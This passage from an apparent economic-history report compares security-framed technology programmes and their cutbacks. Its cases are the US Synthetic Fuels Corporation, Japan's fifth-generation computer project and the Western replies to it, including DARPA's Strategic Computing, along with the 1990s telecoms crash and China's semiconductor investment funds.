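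The full $88 billion, spread over a decade or more, would have equalled about 3 per cent of one year's American GDP. The government's payment for Great Plains was about 0.04 per cent of GDP in 1985. The programme politicians announced could have affected the whole economy, but companies built too little of it to have that effect.

### Closed six years early

Congress had said that the corporation would end by September 1997 and "in no event" before September 1992. In December 1985, President Reagan signed a bill that closed it in April 1986, almost six and a half years before the earliest date in the original law.

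Exxon's withdrawal in May 1982 is a better sign that synthetic fuels had become uneconomic than the fall in oil prices that began in the spring of 1981. Prices might have recovered, but Exxon had a great deal of its own money at stake and had decided that the investment was no longer worthwhile. Congress cut the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984, and the corporation closed almost four years after Exxon left. The Department of Energy's budget for fossil fuel research had started falling sharply in 1982. This fits Cohen and Noll's finding that research loses funding before large construction programmes do, although much of that budget had paid for demonstration plants.

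A four-year delay is significant, but it is short for a programme that the law protected for twelve years. Security framing had helped create the corporation but did little to protect it. Oil prices were public, so officials could not hide the bad news as they might with a secret weapon. Most projects also needed private partners, who left when they expected to lose money. Few plants were under construction, so few towns or contractors had a reason to fight for the programme. Reagan's election also mattered, because some of his advisers had been hostile to the programme from the start.

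The corporation's new board lacked a quorum until October 1981, and then it argued over whether to pursue large output quickly or try many technologies. Landsberg and Coda thought this delay might have been fortunate. If the corporation had moved quickly, the government could have had to choose between paying for failed plants and adding subsidies to finish them. Because most of the programme had never started, its early closure is weak evidence that security-driven programmes are easy to stop.

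### Colony and western Colorado

Exxon announced its withdrawal from Colony on Sunday 2 May 1982. Work stopped almost at once, and about 2,100 people lost their jobs. Residents of western Colorado still call the day Black Sunday. Exxon had been building a new town, Battlement Mesa, for the expected workers and their families. The town's owners later marketed the homes to retired people. Local businesses and councils that had prepared for years of growth lost much of the income they had expected.

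The downturn was severe because the boom had been concentrated in a few small places with little other work for so many construction workers. It was also quick because Exxon was spending its own money and could leave without a vote in Congress, although its partner, Tosco, had a federal loan guarantee. The national goals probably made local people more confident that a large shale industry would develop, but the high oil prices of 1980 would have attracted companies to Colorado anyway.

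Government ownership kept the Great Plains plant in North Dakota running. When the partners abandoned the project, the Department of Energy told the operator to keep working, which spared the plant's employees a sudden closure. Taxpayers had already borne the loss on construction, so it made sense to continue as long as revenue covered running costs. Colony, by contrast, was unfinished and had no revenue, and completing it would have required billions more.

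### Was it good insurance?

Supporters could defend synthetic fuel as insurance even though it cost more than oil. With oil at $30 a barrel, Colony's oil at $100 would have cost an extra $70. If the chance of an embargo in any year was 10 per cent, each barrel would have had to be worth an extra $700 during an embargo to justify the subsidy. For Union's guaranteed price of $42.50, the figure is $125. In a shortage, a barrel can be worth more to the country than its price, because extra supply holds down the cost of all the oil it imports, but a premium of $700 is still hard to defend.

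The calculation gives a very different result with the information available in 1980. If synthetic fuel was going to cost $40 a barrel and oil was heading above $45, the insurance would have cost nothing. Supporting some plants was therefore reasonable, but setting a production goal before anyone knew what the plants would cost was much harder to justify.

Stockpiling oil was another way to protect against an embargo. Holding a $30 barrel in storage costs about $3 a year at 10 per cent interest, ignoring the cost of the tanks or caverns. Subsidising one barrel a year from Union's plant would cost $12.50 a year. Storage is therefore cheaper for a one-year embargo, and the plant is cheaper only if the interruption lasts more than about four years. Congress seems to have valued both, because the same law required the president to resume filling the national oil reserve.

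Perry made a more modest case for the programme. He accepted that it would not provide quick relief or standby capacity, but thought a few plants, just large enough to reveal the problems of full-scale production, would teach companies how to build more if the world oil market collapsed for a long time. Some people had argued for such a programme in 1980, but opponents objected that it would not send a strong enough signal to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Landsberg and Coda pointed out that the near-collapse of a large programme sent a much worse signal.

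By this standard the programme achieved something. Great Plains showed that a large gasification plant could run reliably, and Union learned that shale oil was harder to produce than it had expected. The National Research Council found that most of the coal conversion technologies it reviewed had produced little economic benefit by 2001, but considered them valuable options for the future. Knowledge from such projects is worth less if the engineers move to other work and no one builds another plant for decades.

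### A reputation for failure

The closure also affected how people judged later energy programmes. Anadon and Nemet (2013), in *The U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, use the corporation to examine the long-term consequences of perceived failure and the roles of policy consistency and flexibility. The two can conflict. Companies are reluctant to start a plant that takes years to build if Congress may withdraw its support, but a government that keeps every promise may go on paying for plants that are no longer worth supporting.

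Landsberg thought the corporation's production targets were a mistake and its managers had acted too much like investment bankers. But as the corporation was closing, he worried that the whole idea of synthetic fuel had been tarnished "by association" and that the government would refuse to support even sensible research. The Department of Energy had only about $50 million for research and development in the field in fiscal year 1986.

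Energy research was only partly damaged. As part of the closure, Congress moved $400 million to a three-year programme for burning coal more cleanly, and the government funded large demonstrations of that technology in the early 1990s. Officials had also learned to make companies share the cost from the start. In some earlier projects, companies had contributed little more than land and equipment they already owned, or had waited to commit money until the government had paid for the riskiest work.

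## Japan's fifth-generation computers and the Western reply, 1981 to 1993

In 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that people could talk to in ordinary language and that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The project was small and had no military purpose, but it helped persuade the United States, Britain and the European Community to start larger programmes of their own. By the end of the decade, companies selling artificial intelligence were in trouble and the American programme had given up its original goal.

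### A computer that draws conclusions

Engineers grouped the first four generations of computers by their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with very large numbers of components. For the fifth generation, the Japanese researchers planned to use similar chips in a machine that would work out answers from stored facts and rules. About a thousand processors would share the work, whereas an ordinary computer of the time carried out a list of instructions one after another.

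They began with Prolog, a language for writing programs as logical statements. A very short Prolog program might read:

```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Aiko is Ben's parent, and Ben is Chie's. The third is the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks for Aiko's grandchildren with the query `grandparent(aiko, Who)`. No stored fact matches, so the machine looks for a rule whose conclusion does. It substitutes Aiko for X, which leaves two searches. It looks for a child of Aiko and finds Ben, then looks for a child of Ben and finds Chie. It answers that Who is Chie, although the programmer never told it which steps to take.

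The machine has made three logical inferences by applying one rule and matching two facts. A summary of Japan's plans in the US Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983) equates one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so this query would take at least 300 instructions. The summary gives the target as 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. The project's first machine had a target of 30,000, according to Gaines in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, so the researchers needed to increase the speed more than 3,000-fold.

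They expected much of the increase to come from parallel processing. If Aiko had four children, four processors could search for her grandchildren at once, each looking for one child's children. But sending a processor a small task may take longer than the task itself, and some steps have to wait for others, as when the machine must find Ben before it can look for his children. Prolog's designers had also written it for computers that do one thing at a time, so the Japanese researchers had to develop another logic language for parallel machines.

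### What Japan wanted and what it built

Japan's main motive was commercial. Gaines explains that manufacturers were learning to make powerful chips in greater numbers than businesses and laboratories could use. Only consumers could buy enough of them, and most would not want a computer that took technical skill to use. A machine that understood speech and ordinary language might sell to anyone. The American intelligence summary also lists Japanese hopes of raising productivity, saving energy and making better use of older people's abilities, but it lists no military aims.

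MITI also wanted the fifth-generation project to produce original research. Much of Japan's software industry was refining American techniques from the 1960s and 1970s, as Cusumano (1989) points out in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*.

The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The Japanese government paid for all of it. MITI had originally proposed about twice as much and expected companies to contribute, but they refused, at a time when American politicians were worried about Japanese industry. Cusumano explains that the companies did not expect the research to lead to products soon, and that the shared laboratory made it hard for any one of them to gain an advantage from the results. Eight companies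 lent researchers at the government's expense. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm.

The work took place mainly at the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology in Tokyo, which opened in 1982. In the first stage, up to 1984, researchers studied existing methods and built the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI, a workstation for running logic programs. From 1985 to 1988 they connected PSI machines to form a parallel computer, the Multi-PSI, and worked on a database for it. In the third stage, from 1989, they were to build a full-scale prototype, but by then the hardware was one or two years behind schedule. By 1992 the project had completed several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, about half the number first planned.

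Many Japanese laboratories had PSI machines, but few researchers outside the project seemed to use them. Ordinary workstations were improving too quickly. Gaines reports that the number of components on a chip doubled about every 18 months between 1973 and 1984. If the speed of ordinary workstations rose at the same rate, a special design that began four times as fast would lose its lead in three years, and an 18-month delay would use up half that time. Makers of ordinary workstations also had far more customers, so they could spread the cost of each new design over more machines. Their customers could keep using familiar software, while buyers of an inference machine had to learn a difficult language that few programmers knew.

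Outside experts thought better of the research than of its commercial prospects. Cusumano reports that an American team that reviewed the project's progress up to 1987 praised its "superb software engineering design work" and found its hardware world-class. The team was concerned that the project relied so heavily on logic programming. The project left out Lisp, the language most AI researchers used, and neural networks, which learn from examples.

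Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, called the project a "major success" when it ended. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) argues that critics ignored the project's influence on Japanese software research and on how governments organise joint research. He thought the most valuable part was the planning, which brought experts together and gave Japanese industry a shared view of the future. He also claims that there was no alternative to logic in 1982, because neural networks were at least seven years away. This is an overstatement, since MITI could have divided the money between logic programming and other approaches that researchers were already using. MITI was by then planning another computing project, and Treleaven noticed that the new plan was almost the same as the old one, with neural networks in place of logic.

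### How a research project became a threat

The announcement shocked Western computer scientists, partly because Japan had already overtaken American companies in other industries. Many journalists also confused the fifth-generation project with a separate Japanese programme to build supercomputers for scientific calculation. The supercomputer programme directly challenged an existing American industry, whereas the fifth-generation machines would have competed only with a few specialised computers for AI research.

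In January 1983 American officials had not agreed on a reply. In its memorandum, the intelligence staff asked agencies how a successful Japanese machine would affect them and whether the government should pay for an American one. The memorandum reported that opinions "differed dramatically" and that there was no strong commitment to a concentrated response. Congress approved such a response less than eleven months later.

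In 1983, Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, a field Americans had invented. Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future", according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. He was an expert, but he also stood to gain from the alarm, because the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had long funded his work and he helped found three companies.

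Many computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was exaggerating, but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme. A leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained to him that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat", and recommended spending substantially more. This account comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

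Cooper did not believe in the Japanese threat. He and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and going in the wrong direction. Cooper used the argument anyway, later admitting, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." This is unusually direct evidence of deliberate threat inflation, whereas the Air Force may have believed its own high estimates during the missile gap.

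Some concern was justified, because Japanese companies were gaining market share in memory chips and the Pentagon feared it might come to depend on them for weapons parts. But skill at mass-producing chips was weak evidence that Japan could build a reasoning machine. The American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the following decade.

Japan was also an American ally, so the national security argument depended partly on the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Congress was increasing the defence budget because of that rivalry, and competition from Japan gave it a reason to spend some of the money on AI. Kahn had proposed a large computing programme in September 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out, because he thought the technology was ready and wanted to restore research funding lost in the 1970s. DARPA might therefore have started a programme without the alarm about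 Japan, though perhaps a smaller one.

### Four Western programmes

The replies differed in who paid for them and in how much they had to do with defence.

| Programme | Who paid | Budget | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | Defense Department | $600 million planned over five years; about $1 billion spent from 1983 to 1993 | Machine intelligence, with three military applications |
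| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC (US) | Member companies | About $70 million a year | Shared research on software, chip design, chip packaging and advanced computers |
| Alvey (Britain) | Government and companies | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and easier ways to use computers |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | Community and companies | 1.5 billion European currency units in the first five years, half of it public | Joint research by companies in different countries on chips, software, office systems and manufacturing |

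MCC began in 1983 as an American version of MITI's joint research. In 1984 Congress helped by reducing the damages companies might have to pay under competition law for working together. MCC had 21 members by 1985 and about 400 staff by 1989. Its members disagreed about what to study, paid for different projects and did not always send their best researchers. By 1988 only about 30 per cent of its researchers came from member companies.

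MCC's most ambitious project was Cyc, in which the computer scientist Doug Lenat tried to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. He expected this to take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc never worked as he had hoped, partly because his team could not make so much knowledge consistent. A private company took it over in 1994, when MCC was breaking up.

Britain's Ministry of Defence helped pay for Alvey, but Alvey and ESPRIT were both mainly attempts to keep up with American and Japanese industry. Britain did not replace Alvey with a programme of the same size, while the European Community gave ESPRIT a larger second phase.

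### Strategic Computing's three military machines

Kahn pictured the Strategic Computing Initiative as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make parallel computers possible, which would run AI software for vision, speech, language and reasoning. Cooper insisted on specific military uses at the top because he doubted Congress would pay for general research. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Clinton Kelly, another DARPA official, helped choose uses that seemed within reach of the technology and would interest the armed services. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software to help commanders plan, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*.

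Some experienced engineers doubted the plan early on. Robert Everett, who had worked on Whirlwind and SAGE, thought the armed services needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, feared that young scientists would waste years on problems that were not ready to be solved. Their objections appeared deep inside a Pentagon advisory report in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

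The land vehicle came closest to a public test. In November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 kilometres an hour. It met its goals, but at DARPA's review the next day, one reviewer complained that the contractor was spending its time finding existing techniques for demonstrations instead of bringing in new research. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, though researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued to develop a related one.

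The Navy's software did better. By 1987 its Pacific headquarters was using one program to monitor ships' readiness. With it, work that normally took the staff 15 hours took 90 minutes. The pilot's assistant produced some useful parts before DARPA cancelled it.

Roland and Shiman explain that the vehicle and the Navy's software had different outcomes because progress in AI was uneven. Planning software and speech recognition advanced quickly. The vehicle could not do all that DARPA had promised because it depended on computer vision, which advanced more slowly.

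### Cuts and a change of direction

Strategic Computing never received its planned budget. DARPA intended to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. It spent $68 million in 1985 and had about $104 million available in 1986 and $102 million in 1987. The program's allocation peaked at $132 million in 1988.

The early cuts came from competing defence priorities and deficit reduction, and had little to do with the quality of the research. In 1985 some of the programme's work moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. That December Reagan signed a law that required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. He exempted missile defence and military pay, so other Pentagon programmes lost more. Security framing gave little protection against a programme that could claim to be more urgent, as with NASA during the Vietnam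 War.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and that more money would not produce them. He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the Moon. Annual funding for AI and robotics fell from $47 million under his predecessor to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz preferred parallel computers, which were making faster progress, and DARPA gradually replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing, very fast machines for scientific and engineering calculations. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 with no public announcement.

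It is not obvious when the case for machine intelligence collapsed. If it was at the November 1987 review, DARPA took about five months to cancel the vehicle and less than two years to cut AI spending by a third. Even if it was in 1984, when the advisers objected, the delay was shorter than SAGE's. But DARPA kept the programme's money for computing and changed what it bought, which is easier than closing a programme and losing its budget.

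Japan is a useful comparison because its project had no security purpose. MITI kept paying for logic programming until the project's planned end, despite delays and criticism, while DARPA changed direction about halfway through. If security framing were the main cause of late cutbacks, one would expect DARPA to have held on longer than MITI. The difference probably had more to do with organisation, since MITI had committed to one approach for ten years, while DARPA funded many approaches, depended on annual budgets and often changed its managers.

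### The AI business fails

At the same time, there was a commercial boom in AI, centred on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The best known, XCON, checked customers' orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies and investors were putting about $1 billion a year into expert systems, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

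Many researchers wrote AI software on Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. The market for them began to collapse around 1987, when general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo could do the same work for much less. Lisp Machine Inc., one of two manufacturers that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went bankrupt in 1987.

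Expert systems often gave unreliable answers to questions slightly outside their rules, could not learn, and needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to look after its systems. Few companies could afford that, and the systems, which were supposed to replace scarce experts, required them to hire new ones. Software companies also sold empty "shells" and left customers to write the rules, which was the most expensive part of the job.

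The companies disappeared over many years rather than in a single crash. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999, while Teknowledge lasted into the 2000s. IntelliCorp moved its main product to personal computers and sold its remaining assets in 2019. Still, expert systems went out of fashion with investors, and some of their techniques became ordinary features of database software.

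In 1984 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale University, described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, Japan gave up, new companies closed and nobody could get money for anything called AI. People were already calling this possibility an "AI Winter". According to Communications of the ACM, much of this worst case came true and the slump lasted two decades. By 2010, references to AI in a large collection of English books were less than a third as common as at their peak.

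That count probably exaggerates the decline in research. Many scientists continued similar work under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". AI also became a standard part of computer science degrees around 1990. In South Korea, both funding and publications rose while the American market was shrinking.

The sums were too small to harm the wider economy. The $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 was about 0.02 per cent of American GDP, roughly a hundredth of the share invested in railways in the 1870s and 1880s. Strategic Computing's largest annual budget was about 0.003 per cent of GDP. Japan's project cost an average of 5.4 billion yen a year, or less than 0.002 per cent of Japanese GDP. The losses fell on a small group of investors, employees and research laboratories.

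### Rivalry and cheaper computers

Cheaper general-purpose computers would have ruined the Lisp machine business even without the rivalry with Japan. At most, the rivalry may have helped the manufacturers for a little longer. DARPA bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as others in the field were turning to ordinary workstations, though it soon changed what it bought.

Expert systems failed mainly because they cost too much to maintain for what they could do. Neither the race nor cheaper hardware explains why they disappointed their buyers. Cheaper computers should have helped, because customers could run the software without a special machine. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also came out of research laboratories in the 1970s, and new companies with university connections sold them in the 1980s. They became a standard business product because companies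 found them useful enough to keep.

The race affected how much governments spent and what researchers promised. DARPA's managers needed military applications and a foreign competitor to win funding, but the technology could not meet the goals those applications set. This may have worsened the later loss of confidence. McDermott included both Strategic Computing and the Japanese project in his warning. But DEC's savings and companies' sales claims had also raised expectations, and no one has measured how much of the disappointment came from each source.

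### What the money left behind

By the autumn of 1988, DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped students earn 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. The agency also paid for a service that made experimental chips so university researchers could test their own designs. People with this training could move to other kinds of computing when funding for expert systems fell.

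DART, a program that came out of the research, planned the loading of military supplies. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI, but give no calculation to support it. They conclude that the initiative failed to achieve machine intelligence but probably used its money as effectively as any government research programme.

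Parallel computing is the best argument for that verdict. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, which could use about 65,000 simple processors at once, and placed at least 16 of the second model with research organisations. Scientists used Connection Machines and other parallel computers for practical calculations, and the American government made high-performance computing a national programme in 1991. But software for these machines was hard to write, and in 1993 Congress's auditors criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware and favouring two suppliers. One was Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine and filed for bankruptcy in 1994. The other, Intel, had a large business in ordinary chips and did not depend on DARPA.

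## Two comparison cases: telecoms in the 1990s and Chinese chips since 2014

Strategic Computing and the AI companies of the 1980s were too small to hurt the wider economy when they failed. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s did far more damage, although the companies building the networks were competing with one another rather than with a foreign state. China's effort to make its own chips, by contrast, has had a strong security motive since it took its present form in 2014, and the government has not yet made a general cutback.

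### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of thousands

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to more competition just as households were starting to use the Internet. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. According to *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006), spending on long-distance networks grew by 29 per cent a year between 1996 and 2001, which means it more than tripled.

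In June 2001 Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies around the world had laid 100 million miles of fibre in two years for $35 billion. At a July 2002 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006), Senator John McCain quoted a newspaper report that the 1996 law had led to more than $2 trillion of investment. That much larger figure probably includes share purchases and takeovers as well as construction.

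Companies justified the construction by claiming that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. Traffic had grown that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* describes an industry report that traced the later claims to a 1997 press release from WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, and to a 1998 US Department of Commerce report that relied partly on WorldCom's data.

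Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that, by the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have had to account for about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, when most had modems that could send at most 28,000. Traffic had been doubling about once a year since 1997. A company that believed the forecast in 1996 would have expected traffic to grow about 65,000-fold by 2000, but it grew about 16-fold.

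Outsiders had trouble checking WorldCom's claim because carriers kept their traffic figures secret. Congress had similar trouble checking the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles. Sidak argues that rival carriers had good reason to believe WorldCom, because it dominated the Internet's main long-distance links and was subject to regulation. But Odlyzko and a colleague had published their lower estimate in October 1998. Two years later, the head of Level 3, another network builder, was still telling financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months.

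Investment had fallen sharply by June 2001, less than three years after an academic paper of October 1998. A single paper is an early marker, so the true delay before the cutback may have been shorter. Prices do not give a clearer date. The price of a long-distance circuit fell by 50 to 70 per cent a year from 1998, but the cost of adding capacity also fell by about half each year, so cheaper circuits were not proof that companies had built too many.

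Even the longest estimate is shorter than the nearly four years that the Synthetic Fuels Corporation survived after Exxon left Colony. Still, the telecoms case shows that commercial competition can keep a boom going after good evidence against it has appeared. Each company hoped to build the largest network and drive the others out, so the boom resembled a contest in many ways, even though there was no foreign enemy.

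### Dark fibre and the crash

News reports in 2001 and 2002 often said that 95 per cent of the new fibre was "dark", or unused, but that figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than the fibre, so a sensible company lays spare strands while the ground is open and adds the expensive electronics later, when it has customers.

A fairer test compares traffic with the capacity companies had already equipped. An analyst's estimate in Laser Focus World put traffic at only 5 to 15 per cent of this capacity on the main Internet links. Some of the gap was deliberate, because networks need backup routes and work badly when full. But about 40 companies had built such networks, many of them between the same cities.

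*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds excess in the routes that companies shared, but not in the routes they physically built. Companies often swapped or leased fibre, so several could count the same route as part of their networks. The finding suggests that they laid less surplus cable than is often assumed, but they still needed enough revenue to pay their debts, and the expected traffic had not arrived.

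Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told the Senate hearing that the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years and owed nearly $1 trillion. The lost value equaled nearly a fifth of annual American GDP. Powell also said that nearly 500,000 people in the United States had lost their jobs. Noam puts the job losses at more than 180,000, possibly for a narrower group of companies, and the worldwide loss in share values at $4 trillion.

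About 87 carriers sought bankruptcy protection between 2000 and 2003, according to Light Reading's *Chapter 11* (2003). The largest was WorldCom, which filed in July 2002 after the discovery of an accounting fraud that eventually came to $11 billion. Fraud made the crash worse but did not start it. Powell pointed out that WorldCom's shares had fallen from more than $60 to about $1 by the day before news of the fraud came out.

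The government treated the networks as essential but did not rescue their owners. The FCC worked with bankruptcy courts to keep calls and data moving, and Powell said customers had suffered only very minor disruption in 23 recent cases. Shareholders and lenders took the losses. Suppliers suffered too, as carriers halved their investment and the industry's research shrank. The industry stabilised in 2004.

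Aerospace had lost more than 400,000 jobs after 1968, so the telecoms layoffs were not uniquely large. But telecoms' financial losses were far greater than those in any of the security-driven episodes from SAGE to Strategic Computing, so a boom can end in a severe bust without an arms race.

### Who benefited from the surplus

Bankruptcy let new owners buy networks for a fraction of what they had cost. Global Crossing, once worth $50 billion, failed in January 2002 with debts of $25 billion. A Singaporean company later paid $250 million for 61 per cent of it, which valued the whole business at less than 1 per cent of its peak. *Is bankruptcy the end or the beginning?* reports that the new Global Crossing believed it could badly damage competitors by cutting prices. Companies that had borrowed more carefully faced a rival that no longer had to repay most of its debts.

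Customers gained a great deal. Fortune (2011) found that Americans' total telecoms bill fell by 22 per cent after inflation between 2000 and 2010, while high-speed home connections rose from 2 million to 74 million. Surplus fibre later carried streamed films, video calls and traffic between companies' computers, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*.

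The surplus was only partly responsible. Most of it was in long-distance cable, while the shortage was in the last stretch to homes and offices. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) explains that many builders ran out of money before connecting customers, so other companies had to invest more before households could benefit.

Some of the equipment also became obsolete quickly. In 2002 operators switched off the first transatlantic fibre cable because a single channel on a newer cable could carry about 18 times as much data. The spare fibre laid in the late 1990s kept its value better because companies could attach newer electronics to it.

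### How China's chip funds work

China is the world's largest importer of chips, and its leaders have long worried that foreign governments could cut off the supply. In 2014 the central government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The fund buys shares in chip companies and their suppliers instead of giving them subsidies, so the state can sell its shares later and receives part of the profit if a company succeeds.

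A company that raises money this way owes no interest on it and has no repayment date. Global Crossing failed when it could not meet its debts, but a loss-making company can survive as long as its shareholders keep supplying money.

The first fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. A second, in 2019, raised more than 200 billion. The third, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). The finance ministry is the largest of its 19 investors, which also include the biggest state-owned banks. Together the three funds equal about 0.5 per cent of China's 2024 GDP, with the spending spread over more than a decade.

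METI puts local governments' chip funds at about 333 billion yuan in 2017, more than twice the size of the first national fund. Provinces, cities and banks often invest in the same factory. Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* explains that local officials compete for famous projects because visible results help them win promotion. The prospect of promotion can lead officials to start building too soon, much as the prospect of votes leads American legislators to protect local plants.

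### The collapse of HSMC

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) began in 2017 and was one of the most ambitious of these projects. It planned to invest 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as the first national fund, and build China's first factory for 7-nanometre chips, then among the most advanced in the world. It hired a former senior executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading manufacturer of chips designed by other firms. It also recruited about 50 TSMC engineers by at least doubling their pay, according to The China Project's *How China's would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* (2020).

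In 2019 HSMC bought a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. American officials had been lobbying the Dutch government to block such sales to China, so the purchase made HSMC look unusually capable.

Building work stopped that December, according to TechNode's *HSMC promised China's first 7 nm chips. It didn't go well* (2020). In July 2020 district officials announced that the project lacked the money to continue, and the district government then took it over. The company closed in June 2021 without selling a chip, according to Fortune (2024).

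The planned investment was 128 billion yuan, which some writers mistakenly report as the amount that vanished. The actual loss is unclear, but KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* refers to billions of yuan of public money that officials had not accounted for.

The district closed HSMC about 18 months after construction stopped, which was quick compared with the American programmes. Its worst mistake was approving the project at all. That mistake is to be expected under a soft budget constraint, because easy money attracts poor projects, but the government did eventually refuse to pay for more.

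### Corruption inquiries and missed targets

In July 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities began investigating people who had run the Big Fund, including its president, Ding Wenwu, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments. Corruption can explain poor choices even if officials judged the foreign threat correctly, because a manager who takes bribes has a reason to support weak companies whatever the United States does. But a sense of national emergency may discourage colleagues from asking questions.

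The programme has missed its best-known target by a wide margin. China aimed to make 40 per cent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. The market research company IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, met about 16 per cent of the country's demand in 2020.

Yet the money also helped build real companies. In 2023 the telecoms company Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had achieved what HSMC only promised, and had done so without the most advanced foreign machines. In June 2026 the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

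Chinese officials evidently think much remains to be done. Their 2026–2030 plan for electronics manufacturing still gives first priority to breakthroughs in every stage of chipmaking, according to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

### Did export controls save weak projects?

The order of events suggests that American controls renewed China's commitment to the chip industry as a whole. The investigations of July 2022 followed a missed target and several failed factories, so China might have scaled back its programme. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and 19 months later China announced its largest fund yet. Fortune suggests that the controls may have encouraged the new fund, but so may the recent successes of Chinese chipmakers.

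The controls also strengthened the case for spending. A foreign embargo was only a possibility in 2014, but by the end of 2022 one was in place for the most advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products. These changes could have turned a factory that was a bad investment in 2014 into a good one, even if the factory itself had not improved.

There is much less evidence that the controls saved particular weak companies. HSMC began before the main restrictions and closed while they were tightening. Tsinghua Unigroup, a large state-backed chip group, is a better candidate. It defaulted on its bonds in November 2020, and in 2022, after a court-supervised reorganisation, a group of Chinese investment firms took control. Its main businesses survived, but most of the bankrupt American carriers did too, so this does not show that the state kept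 a hopeless company alive. Better evidence would be a fund reinvesting in a company that had repeatedly missed its goals for reasons other than the controls.

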